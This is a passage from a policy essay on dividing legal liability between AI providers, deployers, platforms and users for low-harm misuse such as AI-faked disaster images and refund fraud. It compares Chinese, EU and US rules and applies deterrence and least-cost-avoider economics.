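# Dividing accountability between AI providers and users for low-stakes misuse

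## What counts as low-stakes misuse, and who can be sanctioned for it

General-purpose AI tools, such as chatbots and image editors, have made many small wrongs easy to commit. People use them to fake pictures of disasters, doctor photographs for refund claims and put a celebrity's face on an advertisement. The law can punish the person who does this, and it can also put duties on the companies that built the tool, offered it to the public or spread the result. China, the European Union and the United States divide this responsibility differently, mostly through rules made since 2019.

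On 31 October 2026 a resident of Bayannur, a city in Inner Mongolia in northern China, photographed a local hospital from home. The resident added a fake fire using the AI editing function of a phone mini-program (a small app that runs inside a larger one) and posted the picture on a short-video platform. Viewers forwarded the picture and commented on it, and the next day police traced the resident, identified only by the surname Niu. According to 中国互联网联合辟谣平台's *“内蒙古巴彦淖尔一医院大楼起火”图片系AI生成* (2026), a notice on China's official rumour-refuting site, Niu did it for amusement and clicks, and admitted spreading the rumour. In early November the police were still working on the case, the first of its kind in the city.

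Niu is the *user*, who made the request and published the result. The company that trained the image model is the *developer*, and the operator of the mini-program, which used the model in its own service, is the *deployer*. The police named neither, so one firm may be both. The short-video service is the *platform*. The police announced action only against Niu. That was the simplest choice, but whether it was the best depends on how much harm such pictures do and what the companies could have done about them.

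### Cost, harm and number

*Low-stakes misuse* is a wrongful use of a general tool that takes little money, time or skill and does limited harm each time, though it may happen often. A general tool has many lawful uses and was not built for the misuse in question. The definition leaves out the user's risk of punishment, because that is what lawmakers are trying to set. Harm means what one act does to other people, such as a lost payment or a wasted call-out by the fire service. The number of cases is measured separately, across all users, so a trivial wrong can matter a good deal once a few hundred thousand people commit it.

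Refund fraud shows how small harms add up. In *AI"图"谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, Xiao (肖, 2026) described a man in Hunan province who used AI to make pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit. He claimed refunds without returning the goods and resold the undamaged fruit. He did this on more than 100 orders worth a little over 16,000 yuan, or roughly 160 yuan each. One such claim is a nuisance to one seller, but a county court convicted him of fraud for the whole series. Even a single claim can harm a seller beyond the price of the order. Another shop owner spent days disputing one faked photograph of broken porcelain, getting the courier to record the packing and arguing with the platform's customer service.

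A single image was enough to disrupt trains in Lancaster. After a magnitude 3.3 tremor in north-west England in December 2025, a suspected AI image of a badly damaged railway bridge spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half, and 32 services ran late, according to *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (1News, 2025). *Railways* (Hendy, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, explains that Network Rail treated the image like any unconfirmed report, such as a telephone call from a member of the public. This suggests that the AI tool was not wholly to blame, since a hoax caller could presumably have stopped the same trains.

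The sanction may not match any of these measures. In Singapore, Ye Lin allegedly sent a colleague a picture of a saltwater crocodile at a reservoir, made with Google's Gemini and presumably meant as a joke, according to TechSpot's *A man could face a decade in prison* (2026). The picture led to the reservoir's closure, according to TechRadar's *Singapore man faces 10 years in jail for creating AI crocodile image*. Ye could face ten years in prison for allegedly sending one person a picture that took almost no effort to make.

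Because of cases like these, it is wiser to classify misuse by the harm that kind of act usually causes than by its worst outcome. Most fake disaster pictures don't stop trains, and drafters can account for the rare one that does when setting the penalty.

### Intimate images as the upper boundary

Sexual images of real people made without their consent cost as little to make as a fake image of a fire, but they do far more harm, so they fall outside the definition of low-stakes misuse. They are still a useful comparison because they show how lawmakers respond when each case does more harm but costs the user no more to produce.

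The largest known episode began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. LexisNexis reported that a request could be as short as "put her in a bikini". The New York Times, in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated conservatively that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 Grok images that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. "Sexualised" includes bikini pictures, so not all of these images would meet the narrower legal definitions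 of an intimate image, though even a small fraction would be a large number.

For intimate images shared without consent, lawmakers have moved duties from the user towards the platform and the developer. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove such images, including deepfakes and copies, within 48 hours of a request (Hays Post, *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?*, 2026). If a platform misses the deadline, people can report it to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Minnesota went further and passed a law against "nudification" technology itself. Grok's developer, xAI, has sued to block the law, and Masnick, a critic of xAI who writes for Techdirt, thinks it is far too broad and probably unconstitutional. The EU has banned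 certain AI systems that generate such images.

Nobody has put a comparable ban on tools that can fake a flood. Low cost cannot explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases, but severity probably can. Congress passed the 48-hour rule in 2025, before the Grok episode, so it did not need millions of images to act.

### The kinds of misuse

Rumours and hoaxes make up most of the cases that Chinese police publish. *2026年度使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言10起典型案例公布（2026·11·24）* (中国互联网联合辟谣平台, 2026) lists ten typical cases of AI rumours that the Ministry of Public Security released in November 2026. They include a video of a glass bridge collapsing at the Zhangjiajie canyon, a flooded night market in Guangzhou and a false report of norovirus closing schools. The ministry gave the motive as attention and followers in eight cases. The other two involved a fan venting anger and a seller seeking customers.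 Because most of these people were trying to build an audience, losing their accounts may deter them more than a small fine.

In petty fraud, someone uses a false picture to get money from one victim at a time, as in the refund claims. Borrowing a likeness means using a real person's face, voice or name. The seller on the ministry's list used AI to put a public figure into a sales livestream without permission, and the angry fan forged a post in which a performer complained about a cancelled show.

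Failing to label AI-made content is a different kind of misuse, because the content itself may be harmless. Chinese rules require people who publish such content to declare it. One undeclared video does little damage, but the volume of posts is very large. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study of how the rules work in practice, put new posts on the social platform Rednote alone at more than 9 million a day. Low-stakes misuse can also involve copyright, as when a user has an image tool draw somebody else's cartoon hero and posts or sells the result.

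In careless reliance, the user is not lying. Someone publishes a chatbot's false answer or takes an AI-made picture for a real one. Professionals do it too. A bridge under construction in Jiangsu province collapsed in February 2026, killing five people, and a clip supposedly showing the collapse drew more than 10,000 likes. The clip was probably AI-made, and a local television station in Inner Mongolia used parts of it in a news segment, according to Annie Lab's *Viral video of bridge collapse in Jiangsu province likely AI-generated* (2026). Major British outlets made a similar mistake with pictures of an earthquake in Afghanistan and removed them after Full Fact contacted them, according to its *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets*.

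Users can still be punished for carelessness. Police in Xi'an punished a user who had posted a false earthquake death toll without checking it, according to *西安网警通报3起打击整治网络谣言典型案例* (2026), a report from the state news site Xinhuanet (新华网). The police did not mention AI in that case, and people were posting unchecked claims before AI tools existed.

One act often falls into several of these categories. The seller who livestreamed with someone else's face misled buyers and used a likeness without permission, and also broke the labelling rules if they did not declare the AI.

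### Four kinds of sanction

A criminal sanction follows a prosecution and a conviction in court, and can mean prison. Chinese police notices often refer to "criminal compulsory measures", which are steps such as detention or bail during an investigation, not convictions. In a Beijing case from July 2026, police took such measures against a woman surnamed Tian, who had used AI to invent a story about nurses who had paid patients' bills for ten years. Two men who had reworked her story with rewriting software and posted it got administrative penalties, according to 新华网's *北京警方通报3起AI造谣典型案例* (2026).

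An authority can impose an administrative sanction without a criminal trial. In China, the police impose these sanctions on users. In January 2025, the law on public security penalties allowed them to detain someone for five to ten days for spreading rumours and add a fine of up to 500 yuan, with lighter penalties for minor cases, according to Newsgd's *Chinese netizen detained for fabricating link*. A revised version of the law took effect in January 2026. Published cases of disaster rumours mostly end in administrative sanctions. In August 2026, the ministry publicised fifteen such cases, several of them involving rumours made with AI, and everyone involved received an administrative penalty, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China’s cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026).

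American police have no comparable power to punish. The FTC supervises companies. Newsroom America reported that in May 2026 the agency sent a dozen websites warning letters about the Take It Down Act. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities and the European Commission enforce the AI Act against companies.

Civil sanctions begin when the injured party sues for damages or a court order. Victims are suing xAI over Grok's images, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of its own users over the same problem, as Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn recounted on Techdirt. For low-stakes misuse, suing is usually too expensive. No seller will go to court over 160 yuan. Sometimes there is no one to sue. About a week after the Lancaster delays, the picture's origin was still unverified and nobody had opened a formal investigation, as the law firm CMS noted in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025).

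A contractual sanction is a penalty a company imposes under its own terms of use, such as cutting a post's reach or banning an account. These sanctions reach far more people than the police do. OCPL reported that Rednote handled over a million instances of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 AI-made fake posts. But the sanctions do not last, because a banned user can come back with another account, as Wang Jialin, a Beijing lawyer, pointed out when Xiao interviewed him about refund fraud.

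### What the law calls each party

The EU's AI Act uses the terms *provider* and *deployer* rather than "developer" and "user". A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. These definitions come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

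The AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer" can mislead. If the hospital picture had been made in Europe, the company that trained the model would have been a provider, and so would the mini-program's operator if it offered the editor under its own brand. Niu, acting for amusement, would have been neither provider nor deployer, but a shop using the same editor for its advertisements would have been a deployer. The video platform would mainly be subject to the Digital Services Act, whose liability rules the AI Act leaves unchanged. The AI Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour, which gives regulators a way to ask what a provider should have expected.

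The provider role can also pass to another company, but only for high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring. Everyday image editors rarely fall into this category. A company that rebrands or substantially changes a high-risk system becomes its provider. Under Article 25, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider then leaves the role but must normally help its successor with documents and technical access.

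Chinese rules use terms closer to ordinary speech. The *service provider* offers an AI service to the public, the *technical supporter* develops the underlying model or system, and the *user* makes and publishes the content. App stores and platforms have their own duties. According to OCPL, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, concentrates its enforcement on providers and platforms, while the Ministry of Public Security concentrates on users, which is why Niu dealt with the police.

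The user who makes an AI image and the user who misuses it can be different people. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, pictures of a boy buried in rubble drew tens of thousands of shares, comments and likes. Their maker had posted them two months earlier and said they were AI-made. Police detained a different person, in Qinghai province, who had falsely linked the pictures to the earthquake, Newsgd reported.

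The United States has no general scheme for assigning responsibility by role. Federal and state laws each address a particular problem and specify whom they cover. The Take It Down Act, for example, covers platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. In other cases, courts apply the general law of fraud, defamation, copyright and negligence.

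One company may hold several roles at once. xAI developed Grok's image editor, and X, a platform in the same group, built it in. Grok's own account then posted the results, so the group was developer, deployer, platform and, in effect, publisher. Niu, by contrast, posted the material personally. ByteDance makes AI video generators and also owns Douyin, a video platform where these clips circulate. Such companies cannot claim that the tool or the site belonged to someone else, and each role brings its own duties. Ordinary businesses can also hold more than one role. One of the men in the Beijing cases invented a change in car policy to win customers for his employer, which in EU terms could make the employer a deployer.

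The main instruments are these.

| System | Instrument | Whom it chiefly addresses | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Audio-Video Information Services Provisions | Makers and carriers of synthetic audio and video | 1 January 2020 |
| China | Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions | Platforms that recommend content | 1 March 2022 |
| China | Deep Synthesis Provisions | Service providers, technical supporters, users | 10 January 2023 |
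| China | Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Service providers | 15 August 2023 |
| China | Labelling Measures | Providers, app stores, platforms, users | 1 September 2025 |
| China | Public Security Administration Punishments Law | People who spread rumours | Revised version, 1 January 2026 |
| EU | Digital Services Act | Platforms and other intermediaries | Fully applicable 17 February 2024 |
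| EU | AI Act | Providers and deployers | 1 August 2024; transparency duties from August 2026 |
| EU | Digital Omnibus on AI | Adds the ban on intimate-image systems to the AI Act | 27 July 2026 |
| US | Section 230 | Shields platforms | 1996 |
| US | FTC impersonation rule | People who pose as a business or government body | 1 April 2024 |
| US | Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images; platforms | 19 May 2025; platform duty from 19 May 2026 |
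| US (Minnesota) | Nudification law | Those who offer the technology | New in 2026; xAI sued in July to block it |

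## Who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost

Police traced Niu the day after the fake hospital fire appeared, so acting against the user was quick and presumably cheap. After the Lancaster bridge picture stopped the trains, nobody could say who had made it, so the only choices were to do nothing or to ask more of a company. Economists who study law typically assign responsibility to the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

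The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted accident law to minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of avoiding them. The least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, tends to know the risk better than others and to be able to act on that knowledge. It may also be the party that can most easily get other people to behave differently. This matters for AI tools because a developer can't stop a customer from lying to a shop but can make the customer sign in first.

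*Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) reports that in 2019 an EU expert group wanted losses from new digital technologies to fall on whoever could avoid or insure against them at the lowest cost. Applying this principle requires a calculation that differs for users and companies.

### What it takes to deter a user

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time on something else. Becker wrote the expected benefit of an offence as

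p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, Y is what the offender gains, and U is the satisfaction that a given sum brings. Y includes enjoyment as well as money, so Niu's amusement counts. For someone who is indifferent to risk, the formula reduces to a simple rule. With g for the gain, a penalty deters when

p × f > g

If a hypothetical user gains $20 from a fake picture and has a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $2,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. At a 10% chance, any penalty over $200 is enough. Published police cases are a poor guide to the real chance of being caught, because they cover only the people the police found.

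Deterring a habitual cheat takes a smaller penalty, relative to the gain, than deterring someone who cheats once, provided that whoever catches the cheat can link the earlier claims. The man in Hunan who claimed refunds for fake rotten fruit made about 160 yuan an order. If sellers had a 1% chance of exposing each claim, it would take a penalty of 16,000 yuan to deter someone considering a single claim. But he made more than 100 claims, and the chance of at least one exposure over 100 claims is about 63%. A penalty of roughly 25,000 yuan for the whole series would therefore have outweighed the 16,000 or so that he took.

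Because only p × f matters to a risk-neutral user, a government could catch half as many people, double the penalty and get the same deterrence for less money. Taken to its limit, this would mean catching almost nobody and punishing the few who are caught extremely harshly. Becker saw problems with that. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. Offenders may also like risk, and then a tiny chance of a huge penalty wouldn't worry them much. He cited studies of seven serious crimes across American states, from murder to car theft, which found that offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence. People who fake floods may weigh risks differently, but the finding matches what Becker reported as a common view among people with experience of the courts.

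Becker favoured fines where they work, because a fine only moves money from one person to others, while a prison needs guards and buildings. If the authorities caught everyone, the right fine would equal the harm plus the cost of catching the offender. If they catch one person in a hundred, the fine has to be about a hundred times larger to deter as much. A penalty can therefore look out of proportion to a single act, which makes penalty scales harder to set.

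Becker also subtracted the offender's gain from the harm when calculating the net harm to society. This is hard to defend for refund fraud, because the fraudster gains what the seller loses and the subtraction would leave almost nothing. Becker answered that competing thieves use up time and effort worth roughly what they steal. AI weakens this answer, since a fake photograph takes seconds to make. Drafters do better to leave the wrongdoer's gain out of the harm and use it only to work out what penalty would deter.

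### Users who cannot pay or who stay hidden

A $2,000 penalty means little to someone who owns $500. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of a person with $30,000 who causes an accident and owes $100,000. That person will treat the debt as if it were $30,000, because there is nothing more to lose. The rule for deterrence therefore needs a correction:

p × (the smaller of f and what the user owns) > g

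The user in the example has only $500 and a 1% risk of being caught, so the expected penalty is $5, against a gain of $20. Raising the fine to $1 million would not change this, because the user still couldn't pay more than $500. To deter such users, the authorities would have to catch more than 4% of them.

Earlier writers often treated people who can't pay and people who escape detection as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate them, which is useful here because the remedies differ. A larger fine can make up for a low chance of detection, but only if the user can pay it. Better records raise the chance of detection whether or not the user can pay. An account ban requires neither money nor a real name, which may be one reason platforms use it so widely.

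Shavell considered several other remedies. Compulsory insurance suits drivers and factories, but an insurer would probably not cover customers who fake photographs to get refunds. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no assets, but they are expensive to impose. A regulator can order safety measures directly if it knows which ones are worthwhile. The law can also extend liability to someone connected with the wrongdoer, as when employers must pay for harm done by their employees. Shavell expected this to reduce risk to the extent that the other party had assets at stake and could control what the wrongdoer did. Large developers have the assets, but their control depends on the product. A company can monitor what people type into its own website but not what they do with a model on their own computers.

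A start-up that builds an app on someone else's image model may also have far less money than it would need to pay for the harm the app could cause. Shavell showed that the type of liability matters in such cases. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a *negligence* rule it pays only if it took less care than it should have.

Suppose a start-up has $1 million and its app has a 10% chance of causing $5 million of harm. A safeguard costing $80,000 would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth buying for society, because it removes $250,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the start-up can lose no more than its $1 million, so halving the risk is worth only $50,000 to it, and it won't buy the safeguard. Under negligence, buying the safeguard frees the start-up from liability altogether. That removes a 10% chance of losing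 $1 million, which is worth $100,000 to the start-up, so it will buy the safeguard. The negligence rule works better here, but it needs a court or regulator that can determine which safeguards a careful company would have.

### When a company should act as gatekeeper

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who might be able to prevent misconduct but are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries. Kraakman's examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. An AI company is in a similar position when a customer asks for a picture of a burning hospital. Whether it should refuse depends partly on how many honest customers it would also have to refuse.

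A safeguard is worth having when

misuses stopped × harm of each > running cost + (lawful requests blocked × value of each)

Suppose an image tool receives 10 million requests a day, 5,000 of them abusive. A filter that costs $30,000 a day to run stops 70% of the abusive requests, or 3,500 a day. It also wrongly blocks 50,000 lawful requests a day, each worth $0.50 to the person who made it, which brings the total cost to $55,000 a day. Whether the filter is worth that cost depends on how much harm each misuse does.

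| Harm per misuse | Harm prevented per day | Cost per day | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $14,000 | $55,000 | −$41,000 |
| $10 | $35,000 | $55,000 | −$20,000 |
| About $15.70 | $55,000 | $55,000 | 0 |
| $40 | $140,000 | $55,000 | +$85,000 |

A false refund claim of 160 yuan, a little over $20, would clear the break-even point. An unlabelled but harmless cartoon would not.

This filter wrongly blocks only one lawful request in 200, but about 93% of the requests it blocks are lawful, because lawful requests vastly outnumber abusive ones. If the error rate rose from 0.5% to 2.2%, the filter would no longer save more than it costs, even at $40 of harm. A safeguard with the same running cost and success rate that blocked nobody by mistake would break even at about $8.60 of harm. This is a reason to consider labels, sign-ins and records before refusals.

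A developer with no liability has little reason to run the filter, however much harm misuse does, because it pays the costs and other people get the benefit. Full liability can lead it to run the filter even when the total costs exceed the benefits. Suppose each misuse does $10 of harm and the developer loses nothing when it refuses an honest customer. The filter saves the developer $35,000 a day in damages and costs $30,000 to run, so the developer switches it on and comes out $5,000 ahead. But the people whose lawful requests it refuses lose $25,000, so society is $20,000 a day worse off. In practice annoyed customers leave, which limits this effect, but a developer with few competitors can ignore them for longer.

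Some of the people the filter stops will make the same picture with another tool. If half do, the filter prevents only 1,750 misuses, and the break-even point doubles to about $31.40 of harm per misuse. At $40, the filter is still worth its cost if no more than about 60% switch. Similarly, if penalties had already halved the number of abusive requests, the filter would have only 1,750 left to stop, for the same $55,000. Drafters should therefore judge each new safeguard by the harm that remains after existing measures.

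### What happens when one side carries all the liability

A developer has no financial reason to pay for a filter if only users are liable, and users have no reason to hold back if only the developer is liable. If the law had put the whole cost of the hospital rumour on the mini-program's operator, Niu could have posted another rumour of a fire the following week without risking anything.

Liability also affects how often people do something risky, as well as how carefully they do it. Li and colleagues explain that no liability rule gets the frequency right for everyone at once. Some accidents happen even when all sides take proper care. The party that caused the harm bears those losses under strict liability, and the victim bears them under fault-based liability. Only the party that bears them has a reason to do less of the risky activity.

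Li and colleagues would make developers strictly liable for risks they could predict with the knowledge available, because developers know their systems best and usually have the money to pay damages. For operators, meaning those who run or use AI systems, they prefer fault-based liability unless the possible harm is severe, since strict liability would discourage useful activities for little gain. Low-stakes misuse is by definition not severe, so their argument supports fault-based liability for most operators. It gives weaker support for making developers strictly liable in these cases, because Li and colleagues were writing mainly about accidents, where a better-built system does less damage. Building a system better may not reduce misuse, since a picture editor that works perfectly is, if anything, more useful to someone faking a photo of a flood.

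*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) mathematically models the choice between developer and user liability. In the model, a professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, asks an AI system whether to go ahead with something that could harm other people. The professional can pay to check the answer, which exposes some baseless answers. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but customers can't see how much it has spent.

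When the user is liable, the user checks exactly as much as is best for society, but the developer spends nothing on reliability because customers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see and the developer owes nothing when things go wrong. When the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but the user often checks too little. In the paper's example, a user earns 4 by going ahead. There is a 30% chance that conditions are bad, in which case going ahead does 20 of harm to others and costs the user 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of baseless answers. Under the paper's formulas, a liable user checks whenever the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time, while a user who can pass the liability to the developer never checks.

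Each side's care also affects the other's. A liable developer spends less on reliability when it expects users to check, because their checks already prevent some of the harm it would have to pay for. User liability can be the better rule only when the system is of middling quality and checking is worth the effort. Once the system is good enough, developer liability is better, so the best rule may change as the technology improves. De Chiara and colleagues found that if customers could see how reliable the system was, making the user liable would be enough to get both sides to behave efficiently, because the developer could charge more for a better product. This suggests that, where users can pay, publishing test results could achieve some of what liability does.

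They also considered two compromises. In one, the developer is liable only if the user checked the answer. This leads users to check too much, sometimes only to protect themselves, and someone has to prove afterwards that they checked. In the other, the developer and the user share liability. Raising the user's share improves checking but reduces the developer's investment, so the right split depends on whether checking or investment matters more.

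The model suits careless reliance, such as publishing a chatbot's false answer without reading it properly, but not deliberate misuse, where the user wants the falsehood and has no reason to check the answer. It also assumes that both sides can pay, but users often can't.

Splitting the damages can also discourage a developer from adopting a worthwhile safeguard. A safeguard might cost $30,000 a day, stop the same 3,500 misuses as the filter and block nobody by mistake. At $12 of harm per misuse, it would prevent $42,000 of harm a day. But a developer that owes only half the damages would save just $21,000 a day, so it would not adopt the safeguard.

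It is usually better to give each side its own duty and hold it fully responsible for that duty, so that both have a reason to take care. The user answers for making and publishing the fake, and the developer answers for leaving out a safeguard whose benefits would have exceeded its cost. This division makes most sense when each side can prevent harm in a way the other can't. That is normally true of deliberate misuse, because only the user can decide not to lie and only the developer can change the tool.

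### Making the model owner liable by default

Two researchers in the United States have proposed a stronger rule, under which the owners of large AI models would be liable by default when users misuse the models. They compare these owners to landlords. An owner keeps the model on its own servers and rents out access, so it controls the training data, the model and the safety measures. In their view, this makes the owner the cheapest cost avoider, with a landlord's duty to keep the property in a fit state. They point out that OpenAI and Microsoft already promise to protect some business customers against copyright claims over the models' output.

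Under the landlord proposal, an owner can reduce its liability by limiting unidentified users to functions it has thoroughly tested for abuse. It would then avoid criminal liability for what those users do, though it might still owe damages. For registered, paying users, it can keep a record linking each request to its output, which moves liability for harmful content mainly to the user. If a request involves a public figure, the owner must also notify that person, keep the output for longer and warn the user. Once it learns of a misuse, it must prevent users from producing the same content again. Companies that train a model but make no money from it would have no liability.

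The audit trail is the most convincing part of the argument. If records raise the chance of catching a misuser from 1% to 10%, the penalty needed to deter someone who gains $20 falls from $2,000 to $200. More users can afford that, and courts will be more willing to impose it. The records also reduce lawful users' privacy somewhat, which should be weighed against these benefits.

The proposal depends on its weakest claim, that model owners can prevent harm at the lowest cost, and it doesn't measure that cost. Owners can act because they control the model, but that doesn't establish what acting would cost, how many lawful requests it would block, or whether tracing the user would be cheaper. The proposal is mainly about cloned voices, and it opens with a 2019 fraud in which a fake call from a chief executive cost a British energy company €220,000. When a single misuse does that much damage,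 almost any safeguard is worth having. It is less clear that a safeguard is worth its cost when the misuse involves something as minor as a basket of fruit.

Notifying public figures could be expensive too. If one request in a hundred named a public figure, the owner of the invented tool would send 100,000 notices a day, most of them probably about jokes, fan art and homework. Moving liability to registered users also brings back Shavell's problem. If the user has no money, the victim gets nothing, while a wealthy owner owes nothing because it kept good records. That may be acceptable if the aim is to deter misuse, but it is a poor way to compensate victims.

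The proposal also fits hosted models much better than downloadable ones. A company can record requests that pass through its own servers, but it can't see or record requests, or withdraw a function, once people run the model on their own computers. The exemption for models that earn no money accounts for part of this difficulty, but it leaves misusers an obvious alternative. The more of them who switch to downloaded models, the less harm safeguards on hosted models prevent.

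Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley were more cautious in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), a study of American law. They opposed blanket immunity for AI companies, but they found that liability often depends on technical details of how a system works, and they urged courts to consider which designs their decisions would encourage. A default rule is simple to apply, which matters when each case is worth a few dollars. But the filter example supports their caution, because the same safeguard can be worth requiring for one kind of misuse and wasteful for another.

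### An ordered test

The calculations are easiest to use in a fixed order, starting with the person who chose to do wrong.

1. Estimate how much harm a typical act does and how many such acts there are. Leave out the wrongdoer's gain, and don't use the worst case as the typical one.
2. Work out whether a penalty would deter the user. Multiply the chance of catching the user by what the user can really lose, and compare the result with the gain. If the penalty would work at a reasonable cost, sanction the user and go further only if substantial harm remains.
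3. If the penalty would fail, find out why. Better records help when users stay hidden. When users have no money, choose a sanction that takes away something else, such as an account.
4. Compare the safeguards that the developer, the deployer and the platform could each add, looking only at the harm that is left. Subtract the running cost and the value of lawful uses lost, and ignore any misuse that would simply move to another tool. Choose the safeguard with the largest net benefit, and require none if they all cost more than they save.
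5. Hold the company responsible for leaving out that safeguard, rather than for everything its users do. Keep the user liable as well.

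## When to sanction the user

The ordered test starts with the user because the user decides to use a general tool for a bad purpose. Someone who asks an image editor for a burning hospital may be planning a film scene or a hoax, and the editor's provider usually can't tell which. But Niu knew that the hospital in Bayannur was undamaged, chose a real building that local people would recognise, and posted the picture where they would see it. The picture would have harmed nobody if it had stayed on Niu's phone.

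Publishing also separates wrongdoers from people who only made something. Guo Zhilong, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that someone who labels an AI picture as AI-made, as Chinese rules require, will not normally be liable for it, but someone who maliciously crops off the label so that others believe the picture is real may be (Lu, 2026, *4人被刑拘23人受行政处罚 别让谣言干扰抢险救灾*).

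Pursuing the user works regardless of which tool they chose. James Strahler, an Ohio man who sent women fake sexual images of themselves, had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). If one developer had refused his requests, he could have turned to another, but his prosecution did not depend on which ones he used.

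Sanctioning the user achieves little when nobody can trace them, as with the Lancaster bridge picture, or when they have no money to pay a fine. If someone repeats a chatbot's false claim with good reason to believe it, they aren't lying, and a penalty may only teach them to say less.

### How Chinese police handle AI rumours

Guo explained that China's revised public security law lets police detain a person for five to ten days, and also fine them up to 1,000 yuan, for spreading a rumour or falsely reporting a disaster in order to disrupt public order. The act becomes a crime when the rumour seriously disrupts social order. The main offence covers invented emergencies, epidemics, disasters and police incidents. It carries up to three years in prison, or three to seven if the consequences are serious.

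People commit this offence by making up such a report and spreading it, or by spreading one they know to be false, as Jiang (2026) explained in *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content*. Someone who only passes on a rumour is therefore guilty only if they know it is false. Lawmakers had little need to state the same requirement for the person who makes up the report, because until recently it was hard to invent a story without knowing it. Anyone using a chatbot can now do so by accident.

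In April 2023 police in Gansu province, in north-west China, found a false article claiming that a train had killed nine people. They traced it to a man surnamed Hong, whose media company had posted it from 21 accounts. The article had 15,000 views by the time officials realised it was false (Hamilton, 2023, *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*). Hong confessed to feeding elements of old viral stories into ChatGPT to get many versions of the same report, which let him get past the publishing platform's check for duplicates (South China Morning Post, *ChatGPT*). Police searched his home and computer and took criminal compulsory measures against him, in the first publicly known detention over a chatbot rumour.

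Fifteen thousand views is a small audience in China, so Hong's method probably mattered more than his reach. He ran a business, used many accounts and deliberately evaded a safeguard. The police suspected him of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vaguer public-order offence that the authorities extended in 2013 to people who post false news online. The police can therefore open a criminal case over a rumour even if it doesn't describe a disaster.

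Other criminal cases also involved large-scale production. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* (2025) reports that two people surnamed Zhang and Chen each received 13 months in prison after their media company used AI to make a video of a huge fire at an industrial zone in Shaoxing, one of several such videos it had produced for profit. In March 2026, Shanghai police took criminal measures against two suspects who had used AI rewriting to put out more than 700,000 false posts about falling car sales, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. They earned a little over 80,000 yuan, or about 0.11 yuan a post. Each post mattered little on its own, but the volume made the business worth running and prosecuting.

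Commercial motive alone doesn't determine the sanction. A media company in Changsha used AI to invent a story about a 65-year-old fruit seller facing a fine of 1.4 million yuan for having no licence, and the story angered many people online. Police detained two employees for three days. The sanction may have been smaller because a false report of a fine is less likely to cause panic than a false report of a fire.

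During the floods of July 2026, the Ministry of Public Security published 25 cases of disaster rumours. Police had criminally detained four people and imposed administrative penalties on 23 others, and platforms had banned the accounts. AI was one of several methods used. According to ifeng's *拿假汛情博流量？* (2026), one person used special effects to fake a flash flood in a village, another stole a photograph to invent a swimming accident, and a third used AI to make a video of a flooded distillery. Ten days later the ministry published 20 more cases, all of which ended in administrative penalties (Li, 2026, *公安机关持续严厉打击编造传播涉汛涉灾网络谣言*). With the 15 cases from August, that makes 60 cases in four weeks, with only four criminal detentions.

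Police don't punish everyone they investigate. Lu reported that police in Zhejiang province, which a typhoon had just hit, had looked into 89 rumours by the afternoon of 12 July. They had opened formal cases on 32 that had spread widely and done harm, and had penalised 18 people. This is close to the harm threshold a cost calculation would give, although the police apply it case by case and the public can't easily check how.

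### The user who believed the machine

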